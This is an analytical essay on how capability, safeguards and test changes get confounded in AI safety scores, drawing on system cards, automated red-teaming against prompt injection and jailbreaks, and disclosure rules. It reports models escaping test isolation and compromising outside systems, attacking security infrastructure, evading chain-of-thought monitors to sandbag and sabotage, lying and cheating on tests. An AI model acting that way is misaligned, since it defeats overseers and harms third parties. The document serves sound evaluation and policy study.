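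GPT-5.6 is again the most informative case among leading models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains how the company trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still completing their original task, so each side had to keep improving. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, it fails a sixth as often as the best model of four months earlier. One class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on Sol.

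These comparisons are all between different releases, and Sol is also more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI has not published results for GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, which would separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater capability. But the model's card includes something close to a control, a jailbreak test that OpenAI ran without the full set of production safeguards. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on that test. *GPT-Red* (2026), the paper on the attacker, notes that GPT-Red had so far been trained less on jailbreaks of this kind and on attacks over several turns.

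Sol's extra capability was the same in both tests, but its robustness rose a great deal where OpenAI had concentrated its adversarial training and hardly at all against jailbreaks, where it had not. If capability were the main cause, resistance to jailbreaks should have improved too. The comparison isn't conclusive, since OpenAI regards its jailbreak test as unfinished and its results as directional, and jailbreaks may also be harder to train against.

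GPT-Red can't fully explain OpenAI's progress, because some of it came before the company began using this line of automated attackers in training, with GPT-5.3. The failure rate on connector attacks had already fallen from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to 2.9% for GPT-5.2. Other safety training or greater capability could account for that drop, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

### How far can capability carry safety?

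The best argument that capability improves robustness starts with safety training, which every leading model receives before release. A given amount of training achieves more in larger models, because they learn from fewer examples and cope better with attacks that differ slightly from those they have seen. This argument doesn't depend on whether size helps an untrained model. A capable model is also better at telling an acceptable request from a harmful one, which would explain why plain harmful questions succeed much less often on the better models in Wang and colleagues' sample. Developers can also use capable models to find weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, compared with 13% for human attackers. The *GPT-Red* paper concludes that robustness improves when developers scale up the attacker's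 search, the training of attacker and defenders, and the range of practice scenarios together. This requires a company with strong models and a lot of computing power.

The opposing case is that everything on this list except the plain harmful questions requires the developer to do something. GPT-Red broke nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. These were among the most capable models in the world at the time, but that did not protect them from an attacker built with similar ability. Criminals will have access to stronger attackers too, and in the experiments with classifiers, the attacker gained more than the defender when both doubled their spending. A successful attack on a more capable model can also do more harm. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-Red got an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another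 customer's order, which was possible only because the agent could manage prices and orders.

Current evidence weighs against the idea that greater capability automatically makes a model more robust. Differences in training at a fixed size have produced larger and more consistent changes in robustness than differences in size or general ability, and capability helps most against the attacks that require the least skill. The correlations between capability and robustness among leading models are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. But a company that made its next model more capable without changing its safety training would have little reason to expect better resistance to a determined attacker, and it should expect worse resistance to attacks that the old model had been too limited to follow.

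## How does mixing the causes mislead forecasts?

A forecaster who plots the safety of AI products against the capability of their models may find a steep improvement even if greater capability doesn't make models harder to attack. Companies put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so a forecaster who looks only at capability will attribute the safeguards' effect to it.

Epidemiologists call a similar problem confounding by indication. Suppose 40% of severely ill patients and 10% of mildly ill ones would die without treatment, and a drug halves the risk. If doctors give the drug only to the severely ill, 20% of the patients who take it die, compared with 10% of those who don't, so a useful drug looks dangerous. Severe illness also looks only twice as deadly as mild illness in the same records, though it is four times as deadly without treatment. If the drug prevented nine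 deaths in ten, only 4% of the severely ill would die, and severe illness would look safer than mild illness.

Capability is like the severity of an illness, and safeguards are like the drug that treats it. A forecaster who concludes from product scores that capable models are safer could be making the same mistake as a doctor who concludes that severe illness protects people.

### Stronger safeguards for stronger models

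OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to capability. OpenAI tracks its models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It won't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development. When OpenAI published this version in April 2025, it judged that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, even without safeguards.

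Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar rule for chemical and biological weapons. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, it plans to extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. The policy has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, but Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it released Fable 5, adding new classifiers because the model's hacking skills could otherwise cause serious damage.

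OpenAI has followed its rule too. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company has strengthened its hacking safeguards "with each successive launch" since then. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model to reach Critical. AsiaOne reported the policy under the headline *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026). OpenAI says it applied the same principle to biology in June 2025.

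These policies affect how readers should interpret companies' charts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published a chart of how well its models resisted an automated attacker seeking help with hacking. The older models in the chart include Opus 4.6, which has no safeguards that block such requests. Anthropic correctly attributed Fable 5's better result to its safeguards. Someone who reused the chart to show that more capable models resist jailbreaks better would be comparing a model that has these safeguards with one that doesn't.

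### From release date to safety score

A causal diagram can show where such comparisons go wrong. It has a box for each factor and an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. For a safety score, the main arrows are:

- from release date to capability, safety training, safeguards and the test, since all of these change over time;
- from capability to safeguards, because of company policy, and to safety training, because the same training can work better on a more capable model;
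- from capability to the test, because testers replace tests that the best models always pass;
- from capability, safety training, safeguards and the test to the score.

Whether capability itself makes a model robust depends on the direct effect of capability on the score. A plot of scores against capability combines that effect with every other connection between the two. Capability also affects the score indirectly, through its effect on safeguards. Release date is another connection, since later models are more capable and also face different tests.

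If a company continues its policy of strengthening safeguards as its models become more capable, a forecast of how safe its products will be should include the safety gains from those safeguards, but a forecast of how a model will behave without its safeguards should exclude them.

Comparing models released on the same day controls for the release date but not for the developer's policy on safeguards. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna together but listed new classifiers only for Sol, the more capable of the two.

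### A forecast that is six times too steep

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Let C be a model's capability and S the strength of its safeguards, in arbitrary units. Let L be the log-odds of a successful attack, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose that

L = a − b·C − d·S

where a is a constant, b is the effect of a unit of capability, and d is the effect of a unit of safeguards. The company adds g units of safeguards for each unit of capability, from a starting level S₀:

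S = S₀ + g·C

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

L = (a − d·S₀) − (b + d·g)·C

A forecaster who sees only capability and attack results will therefore estimate the effect of capability as b + dg. Statisticians call the extra term, dg, omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if safeguards don't work or don't vary with capability.

With b = 0.1, d = 1 and g = 0.5, the estimate is 0.6, which is six times the true value. Suppose capability rises by five more units while the company leaves its safeguards unchanged. The forecaster expects the log-odds to fall by 3, which would cut the odds of a successful attack by 95%. The log-odds actually fall by 0.5, which cuts the odds by 39%. If 10% of attacks succeeded at the start, the forecast success rate is 0.55% and the actual rate is 6.3%.

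Data from more releases would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong number. Testing the method on past releases wouldn't reveal the error either, because its forecasts for products are accurate as long as the company keeps adding safeguards at the same rate.

The forecaster could add a measure of safeguards to the analysis, but under a strict policy, safeguards vary little independently of capability. If the two have a correlation of 0.95 across releases, the variance of the estimate of b is about ten times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so the forecaster would need roughly ten times as many releases for the same precision.

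The rate g can also change, because companies choose it. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't adequately protect the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not commit to following alone. A forecast based on earlier releases assumes g will stay the same under the new policy.

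Safety training can cause the same error even without safeguards. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks that seek help with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the odds of failing to refuse fell by a factor of 7.5. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. A forecaster who attributed it to Astra's greater capability would expect a similar gain from the next model even if OpenAI did no further work on safety training.

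OpenAI says that its main improvements for GPT-5.6 were to the safeguards around the model, while for Astra it invested further in the model's own refusals. A trend line through product scores for both releases would combine these two kinds of progress, and neither will necessarily continue at its past rate.

### When improvement disappears from the scores

Mixing the causes can also make progress look too slow. Suppose each unit of capability lowers the log-odds of a successful attack by 0.3 and safeguards stay the same, but testers use stronger attacks as models improve, which adds 0.4 per unit. The forecaster will estimate that each unit of capability raises the log-odds by 0.1, even though it would have cut the odds by 26% on an unchanged test.

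Changes in tests can easily be this large. Between July and September 2026, fallback and a stronger attacker raised the coding attack rate for Opus 5 from 0.56% to 90.93%. The model's weights did not change. The increase was about 7.5 in log-odds, two and a half times the improvement the forecaster in the earlier example expected from five units of capability.

Companies may also relax a safeguard after launch. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted, and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Anthropic hoped to narrow Fable 5's classifiers as soon as it could. If a company lets more borderline requests through while releasing a more robust model, the product's score could stay the same or get worse. A forecaster might conclude that progress had stalled, when the company had used some of the model's improvement to make the product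 less restrictive.

### Where the safeguards are missing

Mistaking the cause of a safety gain matters most when people use a model without its usual safeguards. In the simple model, removing the safeguards raises the log-odds of a successful attack by d·S. S grows with capability under the usual policy, so product scores become a worse guide to the bare model as capability rises. With the same numbers as before, five more units of capability multiply the ratio of the bare model's odds to the product's by e^2.5, or about 12.

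People who run open-weight models can switch off external safeguards, and protections built into the weights may not hold either. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports raising attack success against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have the same freedom. Anthropic's policy recommends precautions against opportunistic theft at its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and much stronger security at higher ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypting saved copies of the model among the steps it took for Astra. These measures make theft less likely but don't make a stolen model safer.

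A single forecast of "the model's safety" can't cover all of a model's users, because different groups have different protections. Developers who use a company's API don't get the safeguards built into its own products, but they keep some protection. For example, OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions covers Astra on the API, where it stops a suspicious task instead of asking the user to review it. Vetted customers, such as those with access to Mythos 5, have a different set of protections. OpenAI offers its own vetted customers advanced hacking abilities through a restricted programme called Daybreak Blue.

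Companies also use models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic's public models have had classifiers against biological weapons since May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

Missing safeguards contributed to an incident at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal hacking tests in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. The safety of those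 products therefore couldn't be used to predict the risk of testing the models inside the company.

OpenAI then built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This is much better evidence about internal use than a product score, because it measures the models without those safeguards. It still doesn't separate the effect of Astra's greater capability from that of its additional alignment training.

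The difference between internal and public safeguards has since narrowed. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run or other use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for the activity it covers. But the protections still differ by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes for research, close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for public release.

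### Will safety keep pace with capability?

People who argue about whether safety will keep pace with AI capabilities often rely on evidence about different things. In December 2025, the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that safeguards were improving and that "huge strides are being made". BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same research.

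The government's main evidence is the time experts took to find a universal jailbreak, which measures whole systems with their safeguards on. BABL AI emphasises rapid gains in ability, uneven protection, and the UK AI Security Institute's discovery of a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The institute also found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Jailbreak time rose 40-fold in six months, which is equivalent to doubling about every five weeks, so on these figures safeguards improved much faster than capability. But hours of expert work and scores on ability tests have no common unit, and faster growth in jailbreak time doesn't show that the risk of harm fell. To judge that risk, a forecaster would need to know how many attackers the extra hours deter and how much more damage the remaining ones can do.

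The institute's Xander Davies argues more specifically, in *State of Jailbreaks*, that resistance to jailbreaks comes from investment in defences and not from greater intelligence. He reports that scores on capability tests account for only 9.7% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This is evidence against predicting safety from capability alone. But R² measures how closely the results follow a line, not how steep the line is. If some companies invest far more in defence than others, capability could have a substantial effect and still account for little of the variation. "Investment" also covers both safety training and classifiers, so his argument isn't a basis for predicting how well a model would resist jailbreaks without its classifiers.

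The debate over alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, relies more on how the models themselves behave. Jan Leike of Anthropic (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He acknowledges worrying behaviour in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o3, which often lied, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on programming tests. His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but doesn't think this brings the problem any closer to being solved.

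This kind of evidence reflects the model's weights more directly than a jailbreak score measured with classifiers on. It still combines the effects of capability and safety training, and models may behave better when they recognise a test. Better scores for current models wouldn't settle the disagreement between Leike and Hubinger, who largely agree about how these models behave but differ on whether good behaviour will last as models become much more capable.

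Some forecasts state how much effort they assume. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and significant investment in safety. He says "risk is very elastic to how much people try". The 7% is a judgement, not a measurement, but because Greenblatt states its conditions, readers can tell that it wouldn't apply if the investment stopped.

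### Can better models build better safeguards?

Treating safeguards as separate from capability may understate capability's contribution, since better models can help build better safeguards. OpenAI predicts in its paper on pacing that models will soon do most security work, and that this will let monitoring, alignment and security "scale with model capability". It calls all three "safeguards", although alignment training changes the model's weights. OpenAI is predicting how fast these protections will improve, but it gives no measurement of that rate.

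There are good reasons to expect better models to improve safeguards somewhat. A language model wrote the training examples for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, and a better model might write more varied and realistic ones. OpenAI used intensive automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks, then extended GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover them.

In the simple model, this means dividing g into the extra effort companies put into safeguards for more capable models and the improvement in safeguards that comes from better models without extra effort. If g is 0.5 and the second part is 0.2, each unit of capability lowers the log-odds by 0.3 even when effort stays the same. Five units then cut the odds of a successful attack by 78%, compared with 39% with frozen safeguards and 95% in the original forecast. The benefit still reaches only people who use the model with those safeguards.

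Greater capability can also make a safeguard less effective. OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of bad behaviour. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, so the model's behaviour improved while one of its safeguards got weaker. The simple model omits this effect because it assumes that a unit of safeguards has the same effect, d, at every level of capability.

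Browser attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often after Anthropic updated its safeguards. Even if the drop wasn't due to chance, it doesn't show whether better models helped build the newer safeguards or whether staff spent more time on them.

Researchers could test whether newer models help people make better safeguards by building two classifiers with the same staff time and computing power, one with help from an older model and the other with help from a newer one. They would use each classifier to protect the same third model, adjust both to block the same share of harmless requests, and give attackers the same budget against each. If the classifier built with the newer model let fewer attacks through, the newer model's help would be the likely reason. The researchers should then repeat the test with attackers who also use the newer model, because attackers might gain just as much from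 it, and the classifier's advantage would then not last.

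## What do companies disclose, and what would be enough to separate the causes?

In October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Some had all the safeguards of the finished product, one had its biology classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version had neither classifiers nor trained refusals. One test asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions with production safeguards refused every request, while the version with its classifiers off refused 2.1%. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request even with their classifiers off.

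Someone who tested only the finished products would not have noticed that the trained refusals almost vanished between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, because both products refused 100% of requests. A change in ability doesn't explain the drop, since the railfree versions of the two models scored about the same on the task (72.8% and 69.8%). SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the classifiers off.

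It isn't clear what OpenAI changed. SecureBio describes the versions it tested as sharing one underlying checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights. If the updated version also shares that checkpoint, a setting or an instruction, rather than further training, restored the refusals, and this "model-level" safeguard is partly scaffolding. OpenAI does have such a setting. It writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trained the model so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users flagged as high risk. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Jailbreak scores measured after that adjustment combine the effects of the new weights and the stricter boundary.

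### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish more than one score per model, but they break down their results differently. The table compares the cards for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days apart in September 2026.

| Result | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | Harmful requests, hacking ability | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, alignment |
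| With safeguards | Prompt injection, jailbreaks for hacking | Gray Swan's benchmark, workplace tests |
| By component | Injection probes, claude.ai system prompt | Confirmation policy, safety context |
| Previous model on the same test | Yes, for most tests | Yes, possibly in a later version |
| Share answered by fallback | Yes, for prompt injection | Not given for attack tests |
| Over-refusal | Yes, with and without the system prompt | Yes, as a chart, for the model alone |
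| Uncertainty | Some margins of error, counts of broken scenarios | 95% intervals for fixed jailbreaks, none for workplace tests |

OpenAI tests jailbreaks on the model without production safeguards, which measures how well the weights resist attacks but not how much the classifiers add. Anthropic tests jailbreaks for hacking with the safeguards on, so its results describe the whole product and don't show how much of the resistance comes from the weights.

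OpenAI's best component result comes from its workplace tests, where an agent handles email, purchases and similar tasks with ambiguous instructions. A confirmation policy, part of the agent's instructions, tells it when to stop and ask the user for approval. OpenAI ran four models with and without the policy and recorded how often each caused harm such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak:

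| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Users get the policy by default, so those who moved from Sol to Astra saw the rate fall from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without the policy, the rate fell more, from 18.8% to 3.4%, which reflects the improvement in the model itself. The policy more than halved the rate for each GPT-5.6 model but hardly changed it for Astra, probably because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and that training now does much of what the policy used to do. The 0.4-point reduction for Astra could be chance, since OpenAI gives no confidence intervals here, and Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%).

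Anthropic's card reports fallback shares, giving readers information that outsiders previously had to find for themselves. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recounts that an outside tester needed a day to show that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. But it is easy to overgeneralize even from a published breakdown. paddo's summary of the September card, that every successful attack was on the fallback model, is true of the coding tests but not of the browser test.

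### Google, Meta and DeepSeek

Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that includes Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026, offers "simple, structured overviews" of each model. In its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported the results of its automated safety tests as differences from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the rates themselves. The differences show that Google ran both models on the same tests. But a fall of five percentage points could be from 50% to 45%, which cuts the rate by a tenth, or from 6% to 1%, which cuts it by five-sixths. Readers need the rates to calculate each cause's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

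Meta's tests of its agent safeguards, also from 2025, are a rare case of a company measuring two safeguards separately and together. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with neither safeguard, 7.5% with only the classifier, 2.9% with only the program that audits the agent's behaviour, and 1.75% with both. The classifier therefore lowered the rate by about 10 percentage points on its own, but by only about one when added to the auditing program. The agents completed 47.7% of their tasks without the safeguards and 42.7% with both. Meta did not also test a change of model, so the figures separate the effects of the two safeguards from each other but not from the effect of a new model.

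Open-weight developers need fewer results, because people who download a model can leave out any external filter. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported unsafe responses both with and without its own service's filtering. The unfiltered result applies to most people who run the model themselves. Open-weight developers should also report how the model behaves after being fine-tuned to remove its refusals, since the unfiltered result doesn't cover that.

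### Why the same benchmark can be unfair

On Gray Swan's benchmark of fixed prompt injections, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. OpenAI reported 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't establish that Fable 5.1 is eight times as robust as Astra, even though the sets of attacks are nearly the same size (1,804 and 1,810) and both draw on competitions from the first half of 2026.

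The setups differed, however. The Claude models ran with their blocking classifiers and fallbacks on but without injection probes. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra that OpenAI calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint". In Anthropic's comparison, Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those services include.

A comparison like this can still support a ranking if the system with fewer safeguards wins. If safeguards never make attacks easier, Fable 5.1's rate would be 1.0% or lower with probes added, and Astra's would be 8.5% or higher with its safeguards removed. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank ahead whether both systems had safeguards or neither did, and the ratio could be much larger than eight in either case. If Astra had scored 0.5% instead, nobody could tell whether it had better weights or only better safeguards.

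Fallbacks can help the attacker, as they did in the coding test, which contradicts the assumption that safeguards never do. On this benchmark, though, fallbacks made little difference to attacks on Fable 5.1, so the ranking probably holds.

OpenAI's own before-and-after comparison has a similar weakness. OpenAI says the version of Astra it tested had safeguards but doesn't say whether Sol did. If Sol ran without them, the safeguards account for part of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5%. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, compared with about 3 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Some of the difference arises because OpenAI counts single attempts in one test and success within 15 attempts in the other. But OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the internal test, so that test probably makes the new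 weights look more robust than they are.

Independent testing removes some of these problems. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan uses the same attacks on every model, which is an advantage over company cards, but the test conditions still differ if one company's public service has stronger filters than another's. A tracker that tests finished products would also have missed the loss of trained refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, because the classifiers blocked all of those requests.

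### What outsiders lost in September

Anthropic has a sensible security reason for requiring outside testers such as Gray Swan to keep the blocking classifiers on. Its models have become highly skilled at hacking, and a thief could steal or an employee could misuse any outside account with access to an unfiltered version.

Those testers can no longer measure how the weights respond to requests that the classifiers flag, which made up about 95% of requests on the original coding test. They also can't measure what the blocking classifiers contribute, because they have no results without those classifiers. They can still switch the injection probes on and off, and they can count successes among the requests that Fable 5.1 answers itself, though the classifiers determine which requests those are.

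OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio shows what wider access can achieve. SecureBio received the models on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, and had updated versions by 6 November. It finished its report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Under a rule like Anthropic's, SecureBio would have seen only blocked requests.

Anthropic notes in its September card that some external evaluators test versions of the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This training changes the model's weights, so a tester could have a version without it and still face the separate classifiers. Seeing what the model could do with no protection would require removing both the training and the classifiers.

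Government institutes have had more access than most. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described their work with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic had given the two institutes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of protection. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that government testers could study others separately. Anthropic's account is a year older than its 2026 rule and doesn't show whether the institutes still get the same versions. The UK institute is still involved in releases, and OpenAI's card for Astra has separate sections on the institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and monitorability.

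This access lets the institutes work out what caused a gain, but others may still be unable to. For example, the UK institute's staff may know how much of the 40-fold increase in jailbreak time came from classifiers, but readers don't.

Companies that don't want to hand over an unprotected model could instead run outside testers' attacks on it inside their own secure systems and return the scores. The testers would have to trust the company to run the attacks properly, and they couldn't refine an attack as they went along. As a partial check, they could ask the company to run the same attacks on the protected version, then compare those scores with the ones from their own tests of that version.

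### Is a score for the whole system enough?

People who think so can point out that users and attackers deal with the whole system. A person whose agent forwards her private messages doesn't care whether the model or the probe failed. A score for a version that nobody can buy may also mislead the public. For example, one test version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of dangerous biology requests, but a headline giving that figure for GPT-6.2 Astra would have been wrong about the product.

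Some protection also exists only at the level of the whole system. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes its safeguards as "more than the sum of its parts", and some of them look for patterns across many conversations that no single conversation would reveal. A test that sends separate requests to one component can't measure those safeguards. But only component results can show whether the parts do more together than the sum of their separate effects. In OpenAI's workplace tests, replacing Sol with Astra removed 15.4 points without the policy, and adding the policy to Sol removed 10.8, but the two changes together removed only 15.8, less than the sum of 26.2.

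A more serious objection is that component results may help attackers. Someone who learns that a model has almost no trained refusals on a subject knows that the classifier is the only obstacle and can concentrate on it. One possible solution is to delay publication, as security researchers routinely do. SecureBio published on 2 December, two weeks after the release and after OpenAI had supplied the fix. A rounded success rate for each layer also reveals much less than a list of the attacks that got through.

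A single score can't show which protection a company would lose by changing one part of its system, and the parts can change separately. A company can retrain a classifier in days, relax it after complaints about false alarms, or replace the weights of the model it protects. OpenAI listed refusal training, protections against misuse, and monitoring together as "even stronger safeguards" for Astra, but refusal training changes the weights and will not automatically carry over to the next model.

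Some people also use the model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it recently expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations get Mythos. Its code-scanning product, Claude Security, ran on Mythos 5.1 and was open to every enterprise customer. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. SecureBio says trained refusals matter partly because a company may disable the classifiers for trusted customers, and a jailbreak may get past them for everyone else.

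A score for one component can't replace a score for the whole system. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it inferred the product's alignment from tests of Mythos 5, which don't measure the effect of fallbacks.

The whole system's score is the right one for deciding whether today's product is safe enough for its users, but it isn't enough to explain why the product improved or to predict what will happen when a component changes. The security risk of publishing component results is a good reason to delay or round some of them, but a weak reason never to publish any.

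### What the law requires

None of the main rules on frontier AI clearly requires companies to publish results with and without safeguards. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess how well their safety measures work, including against jailbreaks. They also agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators free access to both the most capable version of a model on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model.

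An evaluator with both versions could measure the combined effect of the safeguards and the safety training, but not their separate effects. Companies that sign the code send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary, so the public may never see both results. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It lets companies choose their own tests, so a developer can comply by reporting results only for the whole system. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for both SB 53 and the EU code, which also governs its external testing.

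New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large developers every year from 2028. Auditors would have good reason to ask for results with and without safeguards, because they can't otherwise check a company's claim that a particular safeguard works.

### A minimum set of results

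The results below would let outsiders divide most reported gains between the model, its safeguards and the test. The costs are for one test the size of Gray Swan's coding test, with 8,000 attempts per configuration, and assume 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per attempt. At Fable 5.2's public price, which Anthropic gives as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each attempt costs about $0.52 and each configuration about $4,200. Long agent tasks could cost ten times as much. These figures exclude the attacker's own computing.

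| Result | Reason | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new models, each with safeguards off and on | Separates the model from the safeguards, and shows their interaction | $17,000 for four configurations |
| Share of requests each model answered, with its success rate | Stops a fallback model's failures from counting against the new one | Almost nothing, from existing logs |
| What each safeguard would have blocked, recorded during the runs without safeguards | Shows the overlap between safeguards without testing every combination | About $2,000 |
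| Refusals of harmless requests in every configuration | Reveals gains that come only from stricter blocking | About $1,000, plus grading |
| One unchanged system on the old and new tests | Separates a safer system from an easier or harder test | $4,200, only when the test changes |
| Number of successes in each scenario | Lets others calculate margins of error | Almost nothing |
| A fresh attack on each configuration, with equal time | Prevents old attacks from flattering new models and safeguards | About $60,000 |

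For the first row, a company has to choose whether "safeguards on" means the old model's own safeguards or the new ones. Testing with the old safeguards shows what users had before, and testing with the new ones shows how much of the gain would have been possible without new weights. A company can put a new classifier around an old model fairly easily, but it would have to train a separate probe for that model. If that is too much work, the company should report the old model with its old safeguards and state that the difference includes improvements in the safeguards.

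Recording without blocking takes little extra computing because the company needs to run the safeguards only once on each of the two unprotected models. This estimate uses the 23.7% of extra computing that Anthropic's first classifiers required. Recording gives the miss rate of each layer and of every combination of layers, but only against attacks that did not adapt to being blocked. It also doesn't reveal how a fallback model would have answered.

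For harmless requests, the estimate assumes 10,000 short questions per configuration, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. If the true refusal rate were 0.4% and the questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.12 percentage points, small enough to detect an increase like the 0.38 points in Anthropic's 2025 study.

Companies have already published several of these results. Anthropic ran a two-by-two test in July, comparing old and new Claude models with probes off and on, and published fallback shares in September. After updating some of its alignment tests, OpenAI added Astra's results on the new versions to its card, which is the overlap described in the fifth row. But readers can't combine a fallback share from one company with a two-by-two test from another.

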